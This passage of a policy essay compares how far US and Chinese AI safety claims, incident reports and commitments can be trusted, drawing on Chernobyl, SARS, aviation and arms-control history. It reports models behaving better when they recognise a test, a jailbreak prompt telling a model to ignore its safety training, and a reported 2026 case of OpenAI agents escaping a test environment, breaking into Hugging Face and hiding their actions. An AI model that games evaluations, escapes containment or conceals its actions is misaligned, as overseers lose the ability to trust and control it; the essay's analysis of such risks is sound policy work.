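| 17% | 25% | 30% |
| 39% | 18% | 30% |
| 60% | 12% | 30% |
| 80% | 6% | 30% |

The last model looks four times safer than the first, although they are equally dangerous. Nobody has lied, and the company and the government may both be unaware that anything is wrong.

Real models are unlikely to behave this neatly. Some may recognise a test and misbehave anyway, and some may behave well in both settings. The rates also depend on how believable the scenario is. The reasoning of DeepSeek's model sometimes described the scenario as probably fictional, and a more believable one might have gone undetected. Neo Research attributed the model's low rate to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty. If that is right, the problem will get worse as Chinese models improve.

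For now the problem is at least as serious for American models. Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, told the South China Morning Post that Western companies like Anthropic have invested heavily in research on such risks, while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability. That research may help the Americans notice a misleading result, but it doesn't make the result more reliable, and a Chinese official would be right to ask how much a passing score for Claude shows.

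Neo Research also tried a simpler trick, a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. There seems to be no single Chinese standard of safety, so one company's results are a poor guide to another's.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

Journalists and officials who want a simpler comparison often turn to rankings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The institute is a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. These are its overall scores for summer 2026, with the grades for two of the six areas it covers:

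| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |
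| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

A company's home country is a weak guide to its score. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but xAI and Mistral, both from democracies, scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last.

The index is based on 37 indicators, which include safety benchmark results and whether the company has a whistleblowing policy, a published safety framework or a plan for existential risk. Seven experts read the evidence and gave grades, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. One was Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's safety institute, so the panel was not entirely Western.

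The scores mostly measure what companies do about safety and tell the public, not how dangerous their models are. The Chinese companies got their worst grades where the evidence depends on what they disclose. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review. An F there could mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran tests and published nothing. The three companies did better on current harms, which includes benchmarks that outsiders can run without the company's help. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in that category.

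Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey, though a company could have good reasons to decline either. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. If so, Beijing has already secured safety practices from its companies that voluntary pressure has not secured from xAI.

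### The American testers have a government too

These comparisons rely heavily on CAISI's results, so CAISI's own independence matters. The administration removed its new head in April 2026. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

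CAISI nevertheless published results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and on GLM-5.3 after its release in August. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists four evaluations of newly released models for 2026, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro from before the reported order. All four models are Chinese, and American models appear only for comparison. The order may have lapsed, or officials may have applied it mainly to American models. Either way, the US government has been publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of American ones. Foreigners suspect the same kind of selection in Chinese reports.

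The US centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it is now less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It has still published guidance, including a draft open for public comment until February 2027.

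The rules for testing American models are also secret. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not released the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

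In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The results on test recognition give some reason to take this claim seriously, but no ordinary evaluation could disprove it, because a Chinese model that passed would still fit the claim. Outsiders can't assess the report's classified annex. Congress also has its own interests, and the report recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

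None of this makes CAISI's published figures wrong. Several were unwelcome to anyone who wanted to show that Chinese models are weak or unsafe. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download these models and repeat the public tests.

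An American statement that an American model is safe would deserve more doubt, because outsiders usually can't download the model and the government may not publish the test. A Chinese official reading it would be in much the same position as an American official reading a CAICT certificate.

The American system still has the advantage of being more open to scrutiny. Reporters found out about the June order within days and about the White House's informal oversight by November, and a nonprofit could take the government to court, though it has gained little so far. Nobody has publicly explained why CAICT's published tests covered so little in 2025. It may have lacked staff, preferred subjects that companies would agree to, or had instructions from the ministry. If the ministry told CAICT to hold back its results on loss of control, foreigners would probably see only that it had announced a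 test and published nothing.

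## Would a nondemocratic state report a serious AI accident?

Outsiders can notice when the results of an announced test never appear, but they can't notice a missing accident report if they don't know there was an accident. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company breaks out of a test overnight and copies itself to other computers, and an engineer notices the next morning. Before a foreign government hears about it from Beijing, the news has to pass from the engineer to a manager, the head of the company, a provincial regulator, a national regulator and then the party leadership.

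That makes six handovers. If nine in ten reports of serious accidents get through each one, the foreign government will hear about only 53 per cent of the accidents. If engineers reported directly to the national regulator, three handovers would remain and the figure would rise to 73 per cent. But a shorter chain would not change the last handover, in which leaders who know about an accident decide whether to tell a rival.

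### Chernobyl

The Soviet nuclear industry failed to pass on an important warning before the Chernobyl accident. In late 1983, staff at a plant in Lithuania found that in this type of reactor, inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. According to a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the designers told other plants that they would make changes, but the operators' instructions never explained the danger. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserts the control rods, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

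Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told his superiors that the reactor was intact. His staff were using instruments that could not show more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, and he passed on readings of about that level. According to Adam Higginbotham's *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019), the plant's head of civil defence told him that a stronger instrument had gone off its scale at 200 roentgens an hour, but Bryukhanov refused to believe it.

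A government commission arrived that evening and realised during the night that the reactor had been destroyed. It evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon, but the Soviet government told foreign governments nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats started asking questions in Moscow. Soviet television announced the accident at nine that evening, in a statement a few sentences long.

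Other countries waited almost 68 hours for the Soviet Union to announce the Chernobyl accident. Moscow was badly informed for roughly the first 20 hours, but it knew what had happened for the other two days and kept quiet. An honest plant director would therefore have shortened the delay by less than a third.

That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and surprisingly frank account of the accident. They mostly blamed the operators and played down the flaw in the control rods, and the advisory group had to revise its conclusions in 1992. An AI company could similarly describe a model's escape in detail and blame a careless employee, but leave out that the model had tried to escape before.

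Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl explosion. A state that has an accident must promptly notify others if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. Each state judges for itself whether an accident qualifies, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia is bound by the convention, but it denied having an accident at Mayak. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report one.

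Democracies have also withheld information about nuclear accidents. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. Britons could not read it until 1988. But the public knew about the fire within days, and officials banned the sale of local milk.

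### SARS, COVID-19 and the direct reporting system

China has tried to remove the intermediate levels from its reporting chain entirely. When SARS, a new kind of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002, local offices still passed disease reports up level by level. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang found that one expert report sat unread for three days in January 2003 because it was marked "top secret" and nobody present had permission to open it. China informed the World Health Organization in February but kept hiding cases in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the media in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

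From 2004, Chinese hospitals entered cases of dangerous diseases into an online system that the national disease control centre could read immediately. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia, the kind of case the system was meant to catch. But according to a *New York Times* investigation by Steven Lee Myers (2020), hospitals deferred to local health officials, who did not want to send bad news to Beijing. The central authorities learned of the outbreak when somebody leaked two internal notices online on 30 December.

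In early January, officials in Wuhan limited the definition of a case largely to people with a link to one seafood market. The city then reported no new cases for well over a week, while local and provincial political meetings took place. The direct reporting system was meant to bypass the middle layers, but doctors still had to enter each case, and they worked in hospitals under local control.

The national government also delayed releasing information. The Associated Press obtained documents showing that on 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. A week later, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that he had needed authorisation to release information.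 He and Beijing each had a reason to blame the other. But the commission had ordered laboratories on 3 January not to publish findings about the virus without permission, so the problem was not only local.

A revised law on infectious diseases took effect in September 2025. It gives hospitals two hours to report the most serious diseases and protects people who raise false alarms in good faith. This makes it less risky to admit a problem, which weakens the incentive for concealment described earlier. Nobody will know how well the law works until local officials face another outbreak they would like to hide.

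### Software flaws

A Chinese rule on software flaws is a closer comparison for AI. Since September 2021, companies that find a security flaw in their own products have had to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule also bars sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 engineers at Alibaba discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in free software that ran on huge numbers of servers, and followed normal programming practice by reporting it to the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

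So the rule probably gets information to the government quickly. But the government could use that information for more than repairs, because an unrepaired flaw is also a way into other people's computers. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the system for the Atlantic Council in 2023 and found that the ministry shares reports with bodies including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

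That agency also runs a public database of flaws. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future found that the database usually published flaws faster than its US equivalent, but was unusually slow with some of the most dangerous ones. It suspected that Chinese intelligence was first checking whether it could exploit them. When the company looked again a few months later, somebody had backdated 267 of the 268 flaws it had identified as suspiciously late, which hid the delay. Recorded Future could prove this only because it had kept the earlier dates.

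The reason for the delays is inferred, but the altered dates are hard to explain innocently. American agencies also keep some flaws secret so that their own hackers can use them, under a formal review process whose outline has been public since 2017. Any government could be similarly tempted to withhold a report on an AI accident. If the report explained exactly how an agent had broken into a well-defended network, intelligence officers might want to keep it for themselves.

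### Safer flying and one missing report

Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world in the early 1990s, but they had no fatal crashes from August 2010 to March 2022. China's aviation regulator had worked closely with its American counterpart and with Boeing, and from the late 1990s it required airliners to carry recorders whose data the airlines could download after ordinary flights. The airlines could then see a dangerously hard landing in the data even if the pilot didn't report it.

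It also helped that China bought much of its fleet from Boeing and Airbus, which had their own reasons to want accidents explained, and that Chinese airlines wanted to fly to countries that could ban them. Crashed airliners are also difficult to leave out of the statistics, whereas provinces could apparently keep reported workplace deaths just below their ceilings. Still, this is good evidence that a one-party state can build a system in which bad news gets reported, at least when machines collect the data and foreigners are involved.

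China's aviation regulator has sometimes acted faster than America's. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within about a day of the aircraft's second fatal crash and two days before the United States did. Boeing later admitted that its employees had misled the American regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. However, Beijing would have found it harder to ground a Chinese company's aircraft than a foreign company's.

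In March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived from cruising altitude into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a statement on each anniversary. China produced its preliminary report on time and issued short statements on the first two anniversaries, but has never published a final report. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into the dive. The aviation regulator reportedly refused a later request for information, saying an answer could endanger national security and social stability.

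American investigators helped read the flight recorders, so the US government probably knows much of what happened. But the same international rules forbid foreign participants from releasing findings without the consent of the country in charge. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it let foreign experts join an investigation but gave the host country a veto over what they published. Countries other than China also withhold crash reports. IATA, the airlines' trade association, complained in 2025 that governments had published final reports on only 57 per cent of the accidents from 2018 to 2023.

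The two parts of this record may differ because of what a report would expose. Data on hard landings helps an airline train its pilots and embarrasses nobody powerful, whereas a finding that a pilot had deliberately killed 131 other people would have raised questions about the state-owned airline and its managers.

### Which AI incidents must Chinese companies report?

China has no single law on AI accidents. The strictest reporting deadlines are in cybersecurity incident rules that the Cyberspace Administration issued in September 2025 and that took effect that November. The rules cover events that damage networks, systems or data, and sort them into four grades of severity. The duty to report quickly begins at the second-lowest grade, which includes incidents that expose the personal data of more than a million people or cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

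| What has happened | Whom the company must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cybersecurity incident at an ordinary company | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
| The same, at an operator of critical infrastructure | Its supervising agency and the police | 1 hour |
| Security flaw in the company's own product | Industry ministry | 48 hours |
| Illegal content from a public AI service | The relevant authorities | None stated |
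| Dangerous behaviour in a laboratory that harms no network or data | Nobody, under these rules | None |

The provincial office must report any incident in the top two grades to the national office within an hour. Under the rules, companies that hide an incident face heavier punishment, while those that took reasonable precautions and reported it may receive lighter punishment or none. An official deciding whether to admit an incident would therefore have some reason to do so.

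TC260, the standards committee, issued guidelines for AI emergencies in the same month. According to Concordia AI, they cover three types of incident: harmful content, data security (such as leaks or poisoned training data) and cyberattacks on AI systems. They set four levels of severity, and an example of the highest is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Companies are supposed to prepare response teams, hold drills and notify regulators of significant incidents. The revised Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025, mentions AI risk monitoring but creates no new duties for developers.

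If an AI agent attacked another company, the incident would probably still be reported through this system, because the victim would have to report a cyberattack. But if a model deceived its testers, or escaped briefly inside its developer's own network, the system might never receive a report. The state relies on developers to report such cases. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China's regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

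Western rules give companies more time to report but cover more of what happens inside the laboratory. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases in which a model copies out its own weights. Neither California nor the EU commits to sharing any of this information with Beijing. A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking too closely, as with the disclosure rule for expert advisers.

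### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a way to tell each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) described it as a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and China's public account of the meeting didn't mention it at first.

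Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Americans promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this term. But in the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the channel is for "AI incidents", and the term "super intelligence" does not appear. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two wordings side by side.

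The different names may not matter much, but neither government has defined what counts as an incident under either name. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesman said that Beijing wanted to keep talking but did not describe the channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

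On 10 November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent described a way for each government to warn the other promptly when one of its own country's models had caused serious trouble. This differs slightly from his September proposal. A Chinese model that leaked private data without threatening anyone's security might count under the November description but not the September one. If criminals used a stolen American model to attack a Chinese power station, the September description would clearly cover it, but each government might wait for the other to report it.

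*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

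Officials have also not said in these announcements who would answer a call. Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly in charge of working with China to reduce risks. China has at least as many such bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend sending senior officials and technical experts to the talks together. The channel will need the same combination, because a diplomat who takes a call about an escaped agent has to find someone who understands the message and someone else who can order a company to disconnect its servers.

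Both governments have political reasons to keep the arrangement small. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting, but only if they are mutual and the United States doesn't write the rules alone (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In the same piece, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

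A warning would be most likely in Xiao's case. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American bank by accident, Beijing would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered it. But a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. Suppose 80 of every 100 such intrusions are accidents. If governments call to say the intrusion was accidental after 90 per cent of accidents and 50 per cent of deliberate attacks, a call raises the probability that it was an accident from 80 to 88 per cent. If they call equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 80 per cent. A government that also sends the agents' logs and explains how to stop them is more convincing, and this information is useful even if the other side doesn't believe the intrusion was an accident.

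### Hotlines that nobody answered

China and the United States have had direct telephone links since the late 1990s, but these have worked poorly in crises. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and the US ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official on the phone for hours. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

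The equipment worked each time. A common explanation is that a Chinese official cannot safely say anything in a crisis until the leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that good crisis communication encourages American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Both problems will remain when the subject is AI. All three crises began with something the Americans had done or something that had angered Beijing, so they don't show how China would behave if it had to explain its own accident.

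The Soviet Union and the United States did better with routine messages. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed day and night and exchanged notices of missile launches and movements in a fixed format. Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. Staff on both sides knew what a normal message looked like and had permission to send it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, quoted by Lim and Kok, similarly wants the AI channel to have named contacts and agreed classes of incident. Regular messages about minor incidents would also give officials practice and make a sudden silence easier to notice.

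### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

The best-known AI accident so far happened in the United States in July 2026, before the channel existed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of a test environment. *The Straits Times* reported that investigations had found that the agents tried to hide what they had done. The website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese party journal, discussed the incident within days. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, later cited it as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking, but complained that Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks.

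Beijing therefore learned about an American accident from public sources, without any American official having to decide to inform it. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the accident, but it would have found it hard to stay silent, because the victim was a separate company with its own records and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. It isn't clear that the law would have required disclosure, since California's definition of losing control of a model requires a death or an injury.

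If the damage was serious enough, a Chinese victim would have had to tell its provincial cyberspace office within hours, so the Chinese government might have known sooner than the US government did. The public, however, might never have found out. In the summer of 2022, a hacker advertised for sale what he said were the records of a billion people, taken from a Shanghai police database. Foreigners learned of the leak from his advertisement, but Chinese censors removed discussion of it from social media, and the authorities never publicly confirmed it.

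One American case, especially one with an outside victim, can't show how often American companies report accidents. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, only OpenAI would have had the logs. Such an accident might reveal just as much about whether people can control these systems, but neither country's government has promised to tell the other about it.

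## Do nondemocratic states keep technical commitments less often than democracies?

Commitments about AI are too recent for anyone to have compared how well democracies and nondemocracies keep them. Researchers have made that comparison for older commitments about alliances, trade and money, and the democracies' advantage looks smaller and less certain than many political scientists thought in the 1990s.

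### Why voters might make promises credible

A leader who breaks a public commitment may be punished for it at home. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon called this punishment an audience cost, and argued that it makes democratic leaders easier to believe because voters can remove them. In a democracy, an opposition party also gains by pointing out a broken promise, and a court can hold the government to a treaty that parliament has written into national law.

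Michael Tomz tested the idea on 1,127 American adults in an experiment published in 2007. Some read about a president who stayed out of a foreign war, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down. Disapproval of the second president was 16 percentage points higher, although both stayed out of the war.

A broken threat of war is much easier to notice than a broken promise to test AI models. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Chaudoin found that people without firm views on free trade cared whether a new trade barrier broke an agreement, while people with firm views hardly did. Few voters have firm views on testing AI before release, so many might disapprove of a government that broke a promise to require it, if they heard about it, which depends largely on journalists. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that audience costs depend on press freedom and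 the rules for removing leaders, as well as regime type.

Other researchers doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats that commit them to act, and that voters care more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

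The statistical evidence also has a problem. Earlier studies found that opponents were less likely to respond with force to threats from democracies. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) pointed out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which are more likely than others to lead to war. Suppose opponents resist 60 per cent of threats over territory and 30 per cent of other threats, whoever makes them. If one in ten of a democracy's disputes is about territory and one in two of an autocracy's, the democracy will meet resistance 33 per cent of the time and the autocracy 45 per cent. The democracy would look more credible because fewer of its disputes are about territory, even though elections had no effect on how opponents responded.

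### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also face an audience, though a much smaller one. A politburo or a royal family can remove a leader who embarrasses it, as Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues did two years after he had to withdraw missiles from Cuba. The risk of removal makes a leader's threats more believable only if members of the elite can organise against him and foreigners can see that they might.

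Weeks used records of military disputes to see whether countries that were threatened answered with force. She divided autocracies by type, where earlier researchers had treated them as one group, and found that threats from democracies were no less likely to be met with force than threats from most types of autocracy. Democracies did better than personal dictatorships, certain monarchies and unstable autocracies, but so did the other autocracies. New democracies also did badly.

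Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that these records include many incidents in which nobody demanded anything. They examined 210 explicit demands backed by military threats between 1918 and 2001 and found that democracies were no better than other states at getting what they demanded. Their work casts doubt on the measure Weeks used but supports the conclusion that democracies have no clear advantage.

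On Weeks's theory, Russia is the least credible of the states considered here, since nobody around Vladimir Putin seems able to organise against him. Saudi Arabia is harder to classify. Its royal family deposed a king in 1964, but in 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained many of the princes who might have done the same to him. China more closely resembled an accountable one-party state before 2018, when its legislature abolished presidential term limits, allowing Xi Jinping to stay on as president.

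The elite also has to care about a promise before it will punish a leader for breaking it. Senior Communist Party officials might turn on Xi if he backed down over Taiwan, but they are much less likely to do so if a laboratory skips a test that China promised Washington. Some of them might even approve of skipping it.

In a 2014 study, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that one-party states cooperated more with other countries than personal dictatorships and military regimes did. They used a very large set of news reports from 1990 to 2004, which a computer had sorted into friendly and hostile dealings between pairs of states. They attributed the difference to leaders who answer to their party, policies that are harder to reverse and somewhat greater openness. However, they counted friendly acts, which doesn't show whether states kept the agreements they signed.

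Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, also studied compliance, and treated the decisions to sign a treaty and to obey it as connected. The results suggest that the institutions that make a state keep its word may not be unique to democracies, and that earlier evidence of a democratic advantage may have come from grouping all autocracies together.

### Promises that were easy to keep

In a 2000 study of wars from 1816 to 1944, Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that states honoured their alliances about three-quarters of the time. In 2003 Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliances. In 2004, however, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid, and argued that this was because the majority behind a costly policy can change.

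Countries that keep a commitment may have meant to act that way before they signed it. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, can accept a rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, and that the rule of law helped more than democracy did. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the IMF had encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed their restrictions, so most signatories already meant to comply. When von Stein allowed for this, much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, and again found that signing made a difference.

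George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made a more general version of this objection in 1996, arguing that governments mostly obey treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. If so, a state's perfect record on easy promises is little evidence of what it will do when a promise becomes hard to keep.

On some treaties, autocracies look better than democracies. When Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett counted in 2013, foreign investors had brought no arbitration cases against Qatar or Belarus, but 15 against Canada and 19 against Mexico. Qatar may have treated investors well, but fewer investors may have had anything to complain about, or those who did may have been afraid to complain.

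The closest precedent for a US–China promise about AI is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The American security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. At that time, Xi was reorganising the armed forces, and the United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

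China seems to have kept the promise for as long as it suited its other plans. But FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so it would have recorded the same decline if the hackers had just become more careful.

### What seventeen Chinese companies promised

Most AI promises so far have come from companies. Around the Seoul summit in May 2024 and in the months after it, 20 companies promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would each publish a plan for managing severe risks. The plan had to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Three of the companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese.

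In December 2024 an industry alliance under CAICT released commitments that, according to AI Frontiers, closely mirror the Seoul text. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under the name of CnAISDA, adding slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation, but this time DeepSeek did not sign. It may just have been avoiding publicity, but foreign governments had worried about DeepSeek more than about any other Chinese developer that year, so its signature would have been among the most useful.

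AI Frontiers found in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of companies that have published safety plans of the kind promised at Seoul. Comparing that list with the signatories gives a rough idea of the difference:

| Home of the company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a plan by late 2025 |
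|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 15 | 11 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

If each of the three Chinese companies had been as likely to publish a plan as a company from a democracy, and had decided independently, the chance that none would publish was only about 2 per cent. Their decisions were not independent, however, because they work under the same regulator, which had not asked for such plans, and each could see that the others were not publishing one. G42, the Emirati company that did publish a plan, depends on American chips and so had a strong reason to reassure the US government. Pressure from customers and suppliers may therefore explain the differences in the table just as well as democracy does.

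Publishing a plan is also only the first and easiest part of the promise. A company can publish a plan with thresholds so high that no model will reach them.

By 2026 some Chinese companies were disclosing more, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. But the core of the Seoul promise was to tell people in advance what danger would stop a release, which is a different kind of disclosure. All three Chinese companies in that summer's AI Safety Index failed on risk assessment.

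### Western companies that changed their minds

Companies in democracies published more detailed promises and then weakened some of them. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

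That argument is reasonable, but it would excuse almost any developer in a race, including a Chinese one. The original promise would have been most valuable when rivals refused to pause, which is also when keeping it would have hurt Anthropic most. If a company that talks about safety as much as Anthropic does would not keep such a promise alone, a Chinese company probably won't either, and any agreement to pause would have to bind companies in both countries at once.

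OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes in public, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has lowered a threshold it never published. A simple count of weakened promises would therefore wrongly make Anthropic look less reliable than 01.AI.

### When a new government leaves

American promises can also end when voters choose a new president. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under Richard Nixon and left it in 2002 under George W. Bush. It joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in January 2026.

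The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the most awkward case for the view that democracies keep technical commitments more reliably. Iran promised to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed them about a year later. Iran had hidden nuclear facilities in the past, so it probably complied in large part because of the inspections.

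Leaving an agreement isn't always a breach. The missile treaty and the Paris agreement both let members withdraw after giving notice, and the United States left the INF Treaty only after accusing Russia of violating it. In a study of alliances between 1919 and 1989, Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that nondemocratic states were more likely to break an alliance after a leader with different supporters took power, while such changes had little effect in democracies. Alliances may be unusual, because both main American parties have usually supported them, and an AI agreement doesn't yet have similar support.

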